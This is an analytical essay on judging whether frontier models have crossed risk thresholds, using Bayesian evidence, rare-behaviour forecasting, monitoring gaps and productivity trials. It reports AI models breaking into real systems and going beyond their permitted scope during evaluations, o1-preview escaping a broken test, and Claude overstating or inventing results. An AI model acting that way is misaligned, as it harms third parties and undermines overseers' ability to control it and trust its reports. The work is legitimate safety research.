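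The probability that a model above the threshold would produce the event is usually the hardest input to justify, because few models have been rated that capable. Rerunning the model that caused the event against several new targets would show whether it succeeds as often as a model above the threshold should. Outsiders have neither reruns nor a count of failed attacks for the deactivated research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so they are guessing at both probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

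Finally, the assessor should find out how the event was discovered. A takeover found in the only log an engineer opened is stronger evidence than one found by searching a million logs for anything alarming.

### Forecasting a behaviour before it appears

Developers would rather estimate a small success rate before release than wait for an incident. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them then at Anthropic, proposed a way to do this from a test in which the behaviour never occurs.

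The method used by Jones and colleagues relies on the variation in a model's answers. A model that usually refuses a request may still give a harmful answer once in ten thousand repetitions. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given request produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. A test that records only one answer per request can't distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion, but over millions of such requests, a developer could expect the behaviour thousands of times in the first case and probably never in the second.

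The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every request in the test.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. Here ψ is a score, S is the fraction of requests that score higher than ψ, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the line.
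4. For a release with n requests, set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous request among the n.

The line is straight because of a result in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a pattern called a Gumbel distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume that these scores do too.

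The danger can grow quickly as the number of requests increases. Suppose the most dangerous request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and the most dangerous in a thousand has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If this pattern holds, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The most dangerous request in 10,000 would then work once in 100 tries, the most dangerous in 100,000 once in ten, and the most dangerous in a million about once in three.

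Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the most dangerous request were that close. Underestimating the danger is the worse error in a safety test, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

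They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole release. They use the repeated-attempt formula with a separate probability for each request, multiplying together the chances that each request fails and subtracting the result from 1. The total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to work.

Jones and colleagues assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt and customers find new uses. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, though they expected longer forecasts to work. Each forecast also depends on only ten values, so an unlucky choice of test requests can make it inaccurate.

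Applying the method to break-ins would be harder still. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one specific text without generating thousands of answers. An agent's attack can take hours and succeed in too many ways to list, so estimating the probability of a successful attack means running the agent many times. A forecast based on agents working alone would also be of little use for predicting what agents that share a message board will do.

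### What an absence of incidents shows

Developers sometimes argue that a model probably lacks a dangerous ability because customers have used it for months and nothing terrible has happened. This is reasonable only to the extent that someone would have noticed any harm.

Let d be the chance that monitoring catches an event. If a company sees no events in n attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/(n × d), compared with 3/n under perfect monitoring. Over a million attempts, seeing no events is compatible with up to about 3 events if monitoring is perfect, about 30 if it catches one in ten, and about 300 if it catches one in a hundred. Only real attempts count towards n, so a million requests for recipes provide no evidence about whether a model can break into a network.

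Anthropic's searches show how hard it is to know d. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during evaluations. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

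The second search is much better evidence than the first, but it was tested on only four known incidents, all of which it found. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also similar, since they all happened in evaluations built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. An incident of a different kind might be harder to find.

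#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this kind of argument. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment unlikely. It also claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without detection. The first claim depends on the second, because a good record is weak evidence if the models could have hidden bad behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

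The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. For any use the gap affected, a lack of alarms from that filter was not evidence of safety.

METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the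 public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their doubt is about the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. If Anthropic's methods would have produced about the same reassuring report whether the risk was low or high, the ratio is close to 1 and the report should hardly change anyone's estimate. Jurkovic and colleagues called their own review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

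If a developer's case for low risk rests mainly on its model's limited capabilities, an unexpected display of ability weakens that case. The developer then can't leave the incident to its monitoring team alone.

An earlier METR review shows the danger of relying on an absence of known incidents. In March, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some misaligned behaviour, so more might remain undetected, but it drew some confidence from the model's record in public use. The incident that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of the same model. It happened during an evaluation, so it didn't contradict the public record, but it had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for about seven months.

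### One success or reliable success

OpenAI's definition of Critical cybersecurity capability doesn't include a success rate, so a model that can carry out an attack once in a thousand attempts arguably counts as capable of it. A critic and a developer may therefore agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

The case for counting a single success is that attackers can often keep trying. If an attempt costs $10 and works once in a thousand times, a success costs $10,000 on average, which a criminal gang can afford. Some successes also need to happen only once. After a model finds a zero-day, its user can exploit the flaw repeatedly, so Heelan's single successful run was worth far more than a 1% success rate suggests. And if the harm is irreversible, waiting for a second success would defeat the purpose of a threshold.

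The case for requiring reliability is that even a weak model will occasionally do something impressive if given enough attempts. A threshold that counted every lucky success would eventually apply to nearly all models, and developers would have to spend as much on safeguards for weak models as for dangerous ones. Reliability also matters because many attackers can't retry freely. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, and someone making a biological weapon might need weeks to discover that a batch had failed.

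The chance of getting caught can matter more than the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has probability c of getting the attacker caught and ending the campaign, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is p / (p + (1 − p)c). With a success rate of one in a thousand and no risk of getting caught, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. A 1% risk of getting caught after each failure lowers that chance to about 9%, and a 10% risk lowers it to about 1%.

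Neither reading suits every threat, so a threshold would be clearer if it specified the number of attempts. The waterworks developer could write that the model must not give an untrained person an even chance of breaking in within 1,000 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.07% per attempt. For an attacker with only one attempt, an even chance requires a rate of 50%.

The larger number is often more realistic for models under development, which OpenAI's Critical level also covers, because a developer may run thousands of copies in training and tests. An attack that succeeds once in a thousand runs could then happen within days, even if no person attempts it.

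The choice also determines how much testing a developer needs to do. Five straight failures rule out a success rate of 50% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.07% takes more than 4,000 straight failures, so a developer worried about a single success can rarely clear a model by testing alone.

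## Weighing behaviour when people helped or the record is incomplete

The calculations in the previous section assume that the assessor knows what the model did and how often it tried. In many cases, a person chose the target or corrected the model's mistakes, and only the developer has the logs. The assessor then has to work out how much of the result to credit to the model and how far to trust the developer's account.

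### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models to spy on companies and governments, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked roughly 30 organisations and succeeded against "a handful" of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work of finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data.

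Human operators chose the targets, built the scaffold that ran many copies of Claude, and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They also approved each major escalation, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

#### Why a share of the work is not a share of the skill

Suppose a criminal attacks a waterworks in ten steps, and a developer's AI model carries out nine of them. If the criminal personally does the break-in, the model has carried out most of the steps but not the one the threshold covers. An assessor should therefore list the steps and identify what each person contributed, such as skill, permission or checking.

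Most of the operators' approvals in the espionage campaign seem to have only given Claude permission to proceed. A program that always answered yes could have replaced the operators if they nearly always agreed with Claude's recommendations, but they were contributing skill if they often rejected or redirected its plans. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected or redirected plans, and an assessor would learn more from that number than from the 80 to 90% estimate.

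The operators probably contributed more by checking Claude's results. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to verify its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of the work that Anthropic credits to Claude was therefore worthless.

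Anthropic based its estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests. At its peak, Claude carried out several operations per second, which is too fast for a person at a keyboard. But Claude was running ordinary scanning programs, which are also fast, so the speed is better evidence of automation than of good decisions by the model. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the estimate leaves out any work the hackers did by hand or with other tools. Including that work would lower Claude's share.

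#### What the same people could have done before

The attackers were well funded and relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools. State-sponsored groups were breaking into companies and governments before they had AI models, so this one could probably have got into some of the same targets without Claude by using more staff or attacking fewer organisations at once. The campaign is therefore good evidence that Claude can multiply the work of skilled attackers, but weak evidence about what it could do for a novice. Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale, but that is a forecast, since no such group took part.

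Anthropic also compared the campaign with a criminal operation it had found a few months earlier, in which people directed the attacks much more closely. The comparison suggests that Claude needed less guidance than before. But the two groups differed in skill and resources, so the improvement may have come partly from a better scaffold.

Outside experts had little to examine because Anthropic did not name the victims, and its report contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own logs. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC at the time that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story because it used the campaign to argue that defenders need Claude. Its admissions that Claude invented results and that the hackers evaded its safeguards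 for a while are easier to believe because they make Claude look worse.

#### No threshold to cross

The campaign is hard to compare with Claude's test scores because Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude the hackers used. Anthropic had begun its cybersecurity evaluations only that February, with Cybench, a set of 40 self-contained hacking puzzles. A puzzle can demand more technical skill than the hackers needed, but it doesn't test whether a model can keep track of attacks on many organisations over several days. The campaign may therefore have required more coordination than the puzzles, but no more technical skill.

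Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so even a complete record of the campaign could not have shown that Claude had crossed one. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then in force, set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and AI research but listed cyber operations only as an area to investigate. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and improved its detection of misuse, but announced no change in any model's formal level. Critics could reasonably object that the policy lacked a cyber threshold, but they could not reasonably claim that Anthropic had ignored one.

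Under OpenAI's definitions, the campaign probably would not have shown a Critical capability either. People approved the main stages, and Anthropic attributed the campaign's success to combining common tools rather than to technical innovation. A High rating would be easier to defend, though it would depend on how well the unnamed victims had protected themselves.

### Anthropic's three evaluation incidents

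Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, made public three of the four incidents that the company found in its own evaluation records. They involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In each run, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left internet access open.

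- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

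#### How much ability the incidents showed

Anthropic reports that Claude used basic techniques and did not find or exploit any complex flaw. The targets were also fairly easy. The two companies that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. In a longer analysis in September, Anthropic added that all 15 systems that ran the package probably belonged to security firms, which install new packages to inspect them.

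Claude had done harder things in planned tests. An earlier Mythos model had already exploited 18 real browser flaws in ExploitBench. *It was in the system card*, a personal blog post by onyxdigital, quotes Anthropic's published results on a benchmark that Irregular built to measure how well models coordinate the stages of an attack. Mythos 5 solved 47.0% on average across nine challenges, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8. An assessor who knew these scores should barely raise their estimate of Mythos 5's peak skill because of the incident.

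The fourth incident, from January, supports the same conclusion. An early version of Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine, so this kind of break-in was not a new ability when Mythos 5 did it. The incidents are better evidence about endurance, because the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

People also helped here by accidentally leaving internet access open. Whether that help matters depends on the threat. A criminal using Claude would have internet access anyway, so the help doesn't weaken the evidence about misuse. But because access was already open, the incidents don't show that Claude could break out of a sealed environment, as OpenAI's agents did by using a zero-day.

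#### If the model believed it was in a simulation

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. If so, the belief barely changes what the incidents show about capability, because the systems were real and Claude got into them. It may even have helped elicit the capability, since a model that thinks nobody can get hurt has less reason to hold back. But the incidents reveal little about stealth, because a model that thinks it is in an exercise has no reason to hide.

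The belief matters much more for propensity, because a model that sincerely believes a company isn't real has not shown that it would knowingly harm a real one. This is only partly reassuring, since a malicious user can deliberately create the false belief. The hackers in the 2025 campaign did something similar when they convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed. The claim had relied on Claude's written reasoning, which further experiments gave Anthropic reason to doubt, especially for Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

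Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11% of replays, rising to 88% when Anthropic added signs that it was. It continued with the plan in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. An explicit notice that the system was on the live internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

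By contrast, when researchers paused Opus 4.7's run and asked, 89% of the time it said the company was real, and 75% of the time it said it had permission to access the company's system. Further evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on its behaviour. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the company from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were only reading. A direct instruction from the operator stopped these actions completely.

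The research model had seemed the most reassuring of the three because it stopped once it recognised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for "cautious optimism". But that was a single run, and apparently an unusual one. When Anthropic replayed it from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later, if each further action gave it another chance to reconsider, or it might have carried on indefinitely.

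Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. An assessor can use the replays without settling that question, because they show directly what made each model stop. The replays are limited, however, because researchers wrote the added evidence, another model simulated some of the responses, and each replay began after the original model had begun its course of action.

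*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models' behaviour, motivated reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models until its partners had agreed to stricter rules. It did not treat the incidents as evidence about a capability threshold. Leaving the formal level unchanged was reasonable, because Claude had shown less skill in the incidents than in the tests. But the incidents undermined Anthropic's assessment of how its models behave, because its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

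### OpenAI's o1-preview and the broken test

An older case is useful because we can now judge the decision in light of later models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. During testing, a version without the final safety training attempted a hacking exercise whose target computer had failed to start. The model searched for the target and found that a setup mistake gave it access to the controls for the test machines. It used them to start a new copy of the target and retrieve the flag.

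OpenAI's *o1 system card* from that month rated o1-preview Low for cybersecurity, the lowest of the four levels OpenAI used at the time. Given 12 attempts at each exercise, the final version solved 43% of the high-school exercises, none of the university ones and 7.3% of the professional ones. OpenAI concluded that the model did not advance the ability to exploit real-world flaws enough for a Medium rating.

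OpenAI called the event "benign" because the model's actions were ordinary system administration, which a competent administrator could have done with standard tools. The model also hadn't defeated any real security barrier, since OpenAI had not relied on the exposed controls to contain the test. OpenAI was impressed that the model, when its goal proved impossible, acquired more access and used it in a way nobody had expected. OpenAI saw elements of power seeking in this.

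There was also reason to take the event seriously as evidence of capability, because OpenAI noted that planning, and changing course after a failure, had been bottlenecks for AI in hacking. An event in which a model gets past a known bottleneck deserves more weight than an equally surprising one unrelated to any bottleneck. METR had tested o1-preview's ability to work autonomously and couldn't confidently put an upper limit on it either. It thought that few of the failures it saw reflected fundamental limitations.

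#### How the judgement looks now

The Low rating has held up fairly well. In December 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card* also rated the full o1 model Low, and reported that o1 had not repeated this kind of behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. The *o3-mini system card* rated o3-mini Low in early 2025. OpenAI did not rate any model High for cybersecurity until February 2026, 17 months after the event. However, these ratings are not fully independent support, because OpenAI based them largely on the same kind of test.

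The score behind the rating was much less stable. When OpenAI retested o1-preview for the December report with an updated method, the model solved 25% of the university-level exercises instead of none, and 16% of the professional ones. OpenAI still considered this too low for a Medium rating. But the first test had clearly underestimated the model, and an assessor would have been right to treat the escape from the broken exercise as a reason to repeat the tests.

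The o1-preview escape now looks more important than "benign" suggests, as a sign of how models behave when a task is impossible. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably had tasks they could not solve. Anthropic's research model went looking elsewhere after its target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 also went looking elsewhere, after accidentally cutting itself off from its target and failing to abandon the task. The pattern looks somewhat stronger in hindsight than it is, because people remember o1-preview's escape for its resemblance to later incidents.

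OpenAI responded by planning harder tests of long-term planning, which measure skill. With little extra work, it could also have given every new model some impossible exercises and recorded what the model did. Anthropic added a test of this kind in 2026, after its own incidents.

### Grading the record

The weakest record is a developer's summary of logs that nobody else can see. A record is stronger if the developer publishes some of the logs, and stronger still if outside investigators can choose which logs to read and can publish their findings without the developer's consent. The strongest record also lets someone else repeat the event.

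The espionage campaign and the o1-preview event are near the bottom of this scale. Anthropic's evaluation incidents started there too, but their record improved in September, when the company published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Some of the evidence was also outside Anthropic's control. The journalist Hakan (2026) reports in the newsletter *Edition 14* that an outsider had correctly identified the malicious package, apparently about a month before he posted about it on 6 September. Public evidence like this is valuable because it could contradict the developer's account.

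An outside review doesn't always check the facts independently. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's risk report to work from, so they could find weak arguments in it but couldn't discover an incident that Anthropic had left out.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope of an AISI evaluation in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The public record of this incident is better in that it doesn't depend only on the developer, since AISI ran the test and published its own reports. The known number of runs also gives a rate of about 21% for that exercise. The figure of six runs out of 141,006 is much less useful because it pools many different exercises.

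| Case | Who holds the main record | What outsiders can check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Almost nothing | Work done without Claude; how often operators overruled it |
| Anthropic's evaluation incidents | Anthropic and Irregular | One transcript and some public traces | The other transcripts |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | AISI | Separate accounts by AISI and Anthropic | How often other exercises would produce the behaviour |
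| o1-preview, 2024 | OpenAI | A short description of the steps | How many runs offered the same opportunity |

First accounts of incidents also change. Within six weeks of its July post, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew its explanation of Claude's behaviour. It then corrected two details of the September analysis, including how many neighbouring systems the research model had entered. Anthropic deserves credit for making these changes publicly, but an assessor who reached a firm conclusion in July would have had to revise it.

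Bayes' rule shows how much a doubtful record should matter. In the earlier waterworks example, the takeover (50% likely from a model above the threshold, 2% from one below) raised the developer's estimate that the model was above the threshold from 20% to 86%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance, whatever the model's ability, that the developer would hear such a story when a member of staff had done the crucial step. The probabilities of hearing the story become 52.5% and 6.9%, the likelihood ratio falls from 25 to about 7.6, and the estimate rises only to 66%. With a 5% chance of a false story, the ratio can never exceed 20, however remarkable the reported feat.

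## Weighing usage data, staff surveys and field trials

OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement are largely about what a model does for the company's researchers over months, rather than a single event such as an intrusion. Usage data and staff surveys are therefore the natural evidence for them. This evidence can also lower an estimate, because people sometimes get much less out of a model than you would expect from its test scores.

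### The self-improvement thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its impact is like giving "every OpenAI researcher" a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One researcher's spectacular success with a model would not meet this definition. Reaching High in this area requires OpenAI only to tighten its security.

A model reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

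OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator. If a generation takes four weeks and "several months" means at least three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before it could confirm that the model was Critical, the point at which OpenAI must halt development. It would also have to show that the model, rather than more computing power or staff, caused the speed-up.

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

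METR, which had access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high.

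Readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. So the disagreement over the threshold does not come only from one side having seen more evidence than the other.

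#### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI didn't state in the announcement whether the system meets the High threshold.

The usage figures make High plausible. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, whereas before June they had run for less total time than humans worked. Fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. This drop in requests is more persuasive than it looks, because the researchers weren't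 trying to improve a statistic.

However, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. A mid-career engineer asks questions too, so an intervention or two in a day's work doesn't rule out High. It would be more useful to know how much the interventions contributed, as with the operators in the espionage campaign. The median also doesn't describe the half of the researchers who use agents least, and OpenAI's definition covers every researcher.

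None of this is good evidence that a model has reached the Critical threshold. An agent can run all day without speeding up the development of the next generation of models, and OpenAI's figures don't measure the time between generations.

### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the research

Anthropic's figures for 2026 seem to contradict one another. In an October securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported an eightfold gain measured by lines of code, which the company thought almost certainly overstated the true gain. Staff in an internal poll estimated a fourfold boost, which the company thought was somewhat too high. Yet in August it did not believe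 research was going even twice as fast.

All of these figures could be accurate, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it 45 times faster. The project still takes about 71% as long as before, which is a speed-up of 1.4. Even if the code appeared instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.43, because the other 70% of the time goes on work such as choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to run and interpreting the results.

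By the same arithmetic, AI would have to cut the time research takes by half to double its pace, and by 80% to reach the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI itself writes that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks. It also warns that its researchers have been running more experiments partly because they have much more computing power.

Another weakness of counting lines of code is that the count can go up even if the research goes no faster. A model can write ten lines where an engineer would have written three, or build tools that nobody would have bothered with before.

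Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% took no staff time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower because supervision takes time.

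Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%. A model might rate Claude's work too highly, for instance by accepting an agent's own description of what it achieved, and Claude has a record of overstating its results. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. The increase from 1% in February is harder to dismiss than the 26% itself, because if the same model applied the same rules throughout, its ratings would have to have become much more lenient to explain the change.

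### Asking the staff

Developers also ask their employees how much a model helps. In a study of how to improve such surveys, METR (2026) notes that the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people. The card for Claude Mythos reported a Slack poll of 130 people, which appears to be the source of the fourfold estimate.

A survey of fewer than 20 people leaves a lot of room for error. If none of 18 randomly chosen employees thought that a model could do a junior researcher's job, as many as 15% of all employees might still think so. If the respondents are volunteers or the model's most enthusiastic users, the error could be larger than any estimate from a statistical formula.

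The wording of the question matters even more. Suppose a researcher using an AI model spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on an important analysis and the other 10 on a dashboard for displaying the data. Without AI, the analysis would have taken her 40 hours and the dashboard 80. If asked how long her week's work would have taken without AI, she would correctly answer 120 hours, which implies a threefold speed-up. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboard and finished the analysis in the same week. If the dashboard is worth a tenth as much as the analysis, AI has increased the value of her work by only 10%.

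METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents gave answers about speed, when value is closer to what matters for the pace of AI research. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about both. The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording of the question.

These are still opinions from an unrepresentative group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains in METR's earlier research.

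METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, use large enough samples, and question managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers might have a better view of what a team produces. But a manager who has just paid for the tools has a reason to think well of them, so it would be worth asking both managers and the people doing the work.

### Two trials with programmers

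The earlier research was a randomised trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, which took two hours on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI.

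Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had forecast time savings of almost 40%.

The setting made it hard for AI to help. The programmers already knew their projects well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Fewer than half of the programmers had previously used Cursor, the code editor that was the trial's main AI tool. Becker and colleagues write that their result doesn't mean AI is unhelpful elsewhere.

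The trial is now of little use for judging a current model's ability, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which date from before mid-2025. In 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take humans at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tests could measure.

The finding about people's beliefs may have held up better. In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown. The programmers thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the programmers overstated the benefit by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold boost was really about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, but 2.7 is a more sensible starting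 point than 4.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 on data from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimated reduction for the 47 new recruits was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include no effect.

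METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they might have to. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks in which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The missing people and tasks are likely to be those AI would have helped most, so METR thinks its estimate is probably too low.

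An outside analyst then looked for such differences in the data METR did have. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the programmers expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the programmer it helped most. These gains are still modest, but no reanalysis can include the tasks that programmers never submitted.

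### The laboratory trial

Biology has the widest gap between test scores and use. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). That summer, the laboratory trial that CSIS cites tested whether such models would help beginners.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 participants with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. They registered their main question in advance, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

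Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. That difference could easily be due to chance. But so few people succeeded that the trial could not have measured a moderate benefit well. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they estimate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

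By Bayes' rule, a result like this should change an estimate only a little. Suppose an assessor thinks AI is equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. A trial of this size would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and would find no significant effect about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. If the trial finds no significant effect, the assessor should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the assessor were considering a tripling instead, its probability would fall from 50% to 22%.

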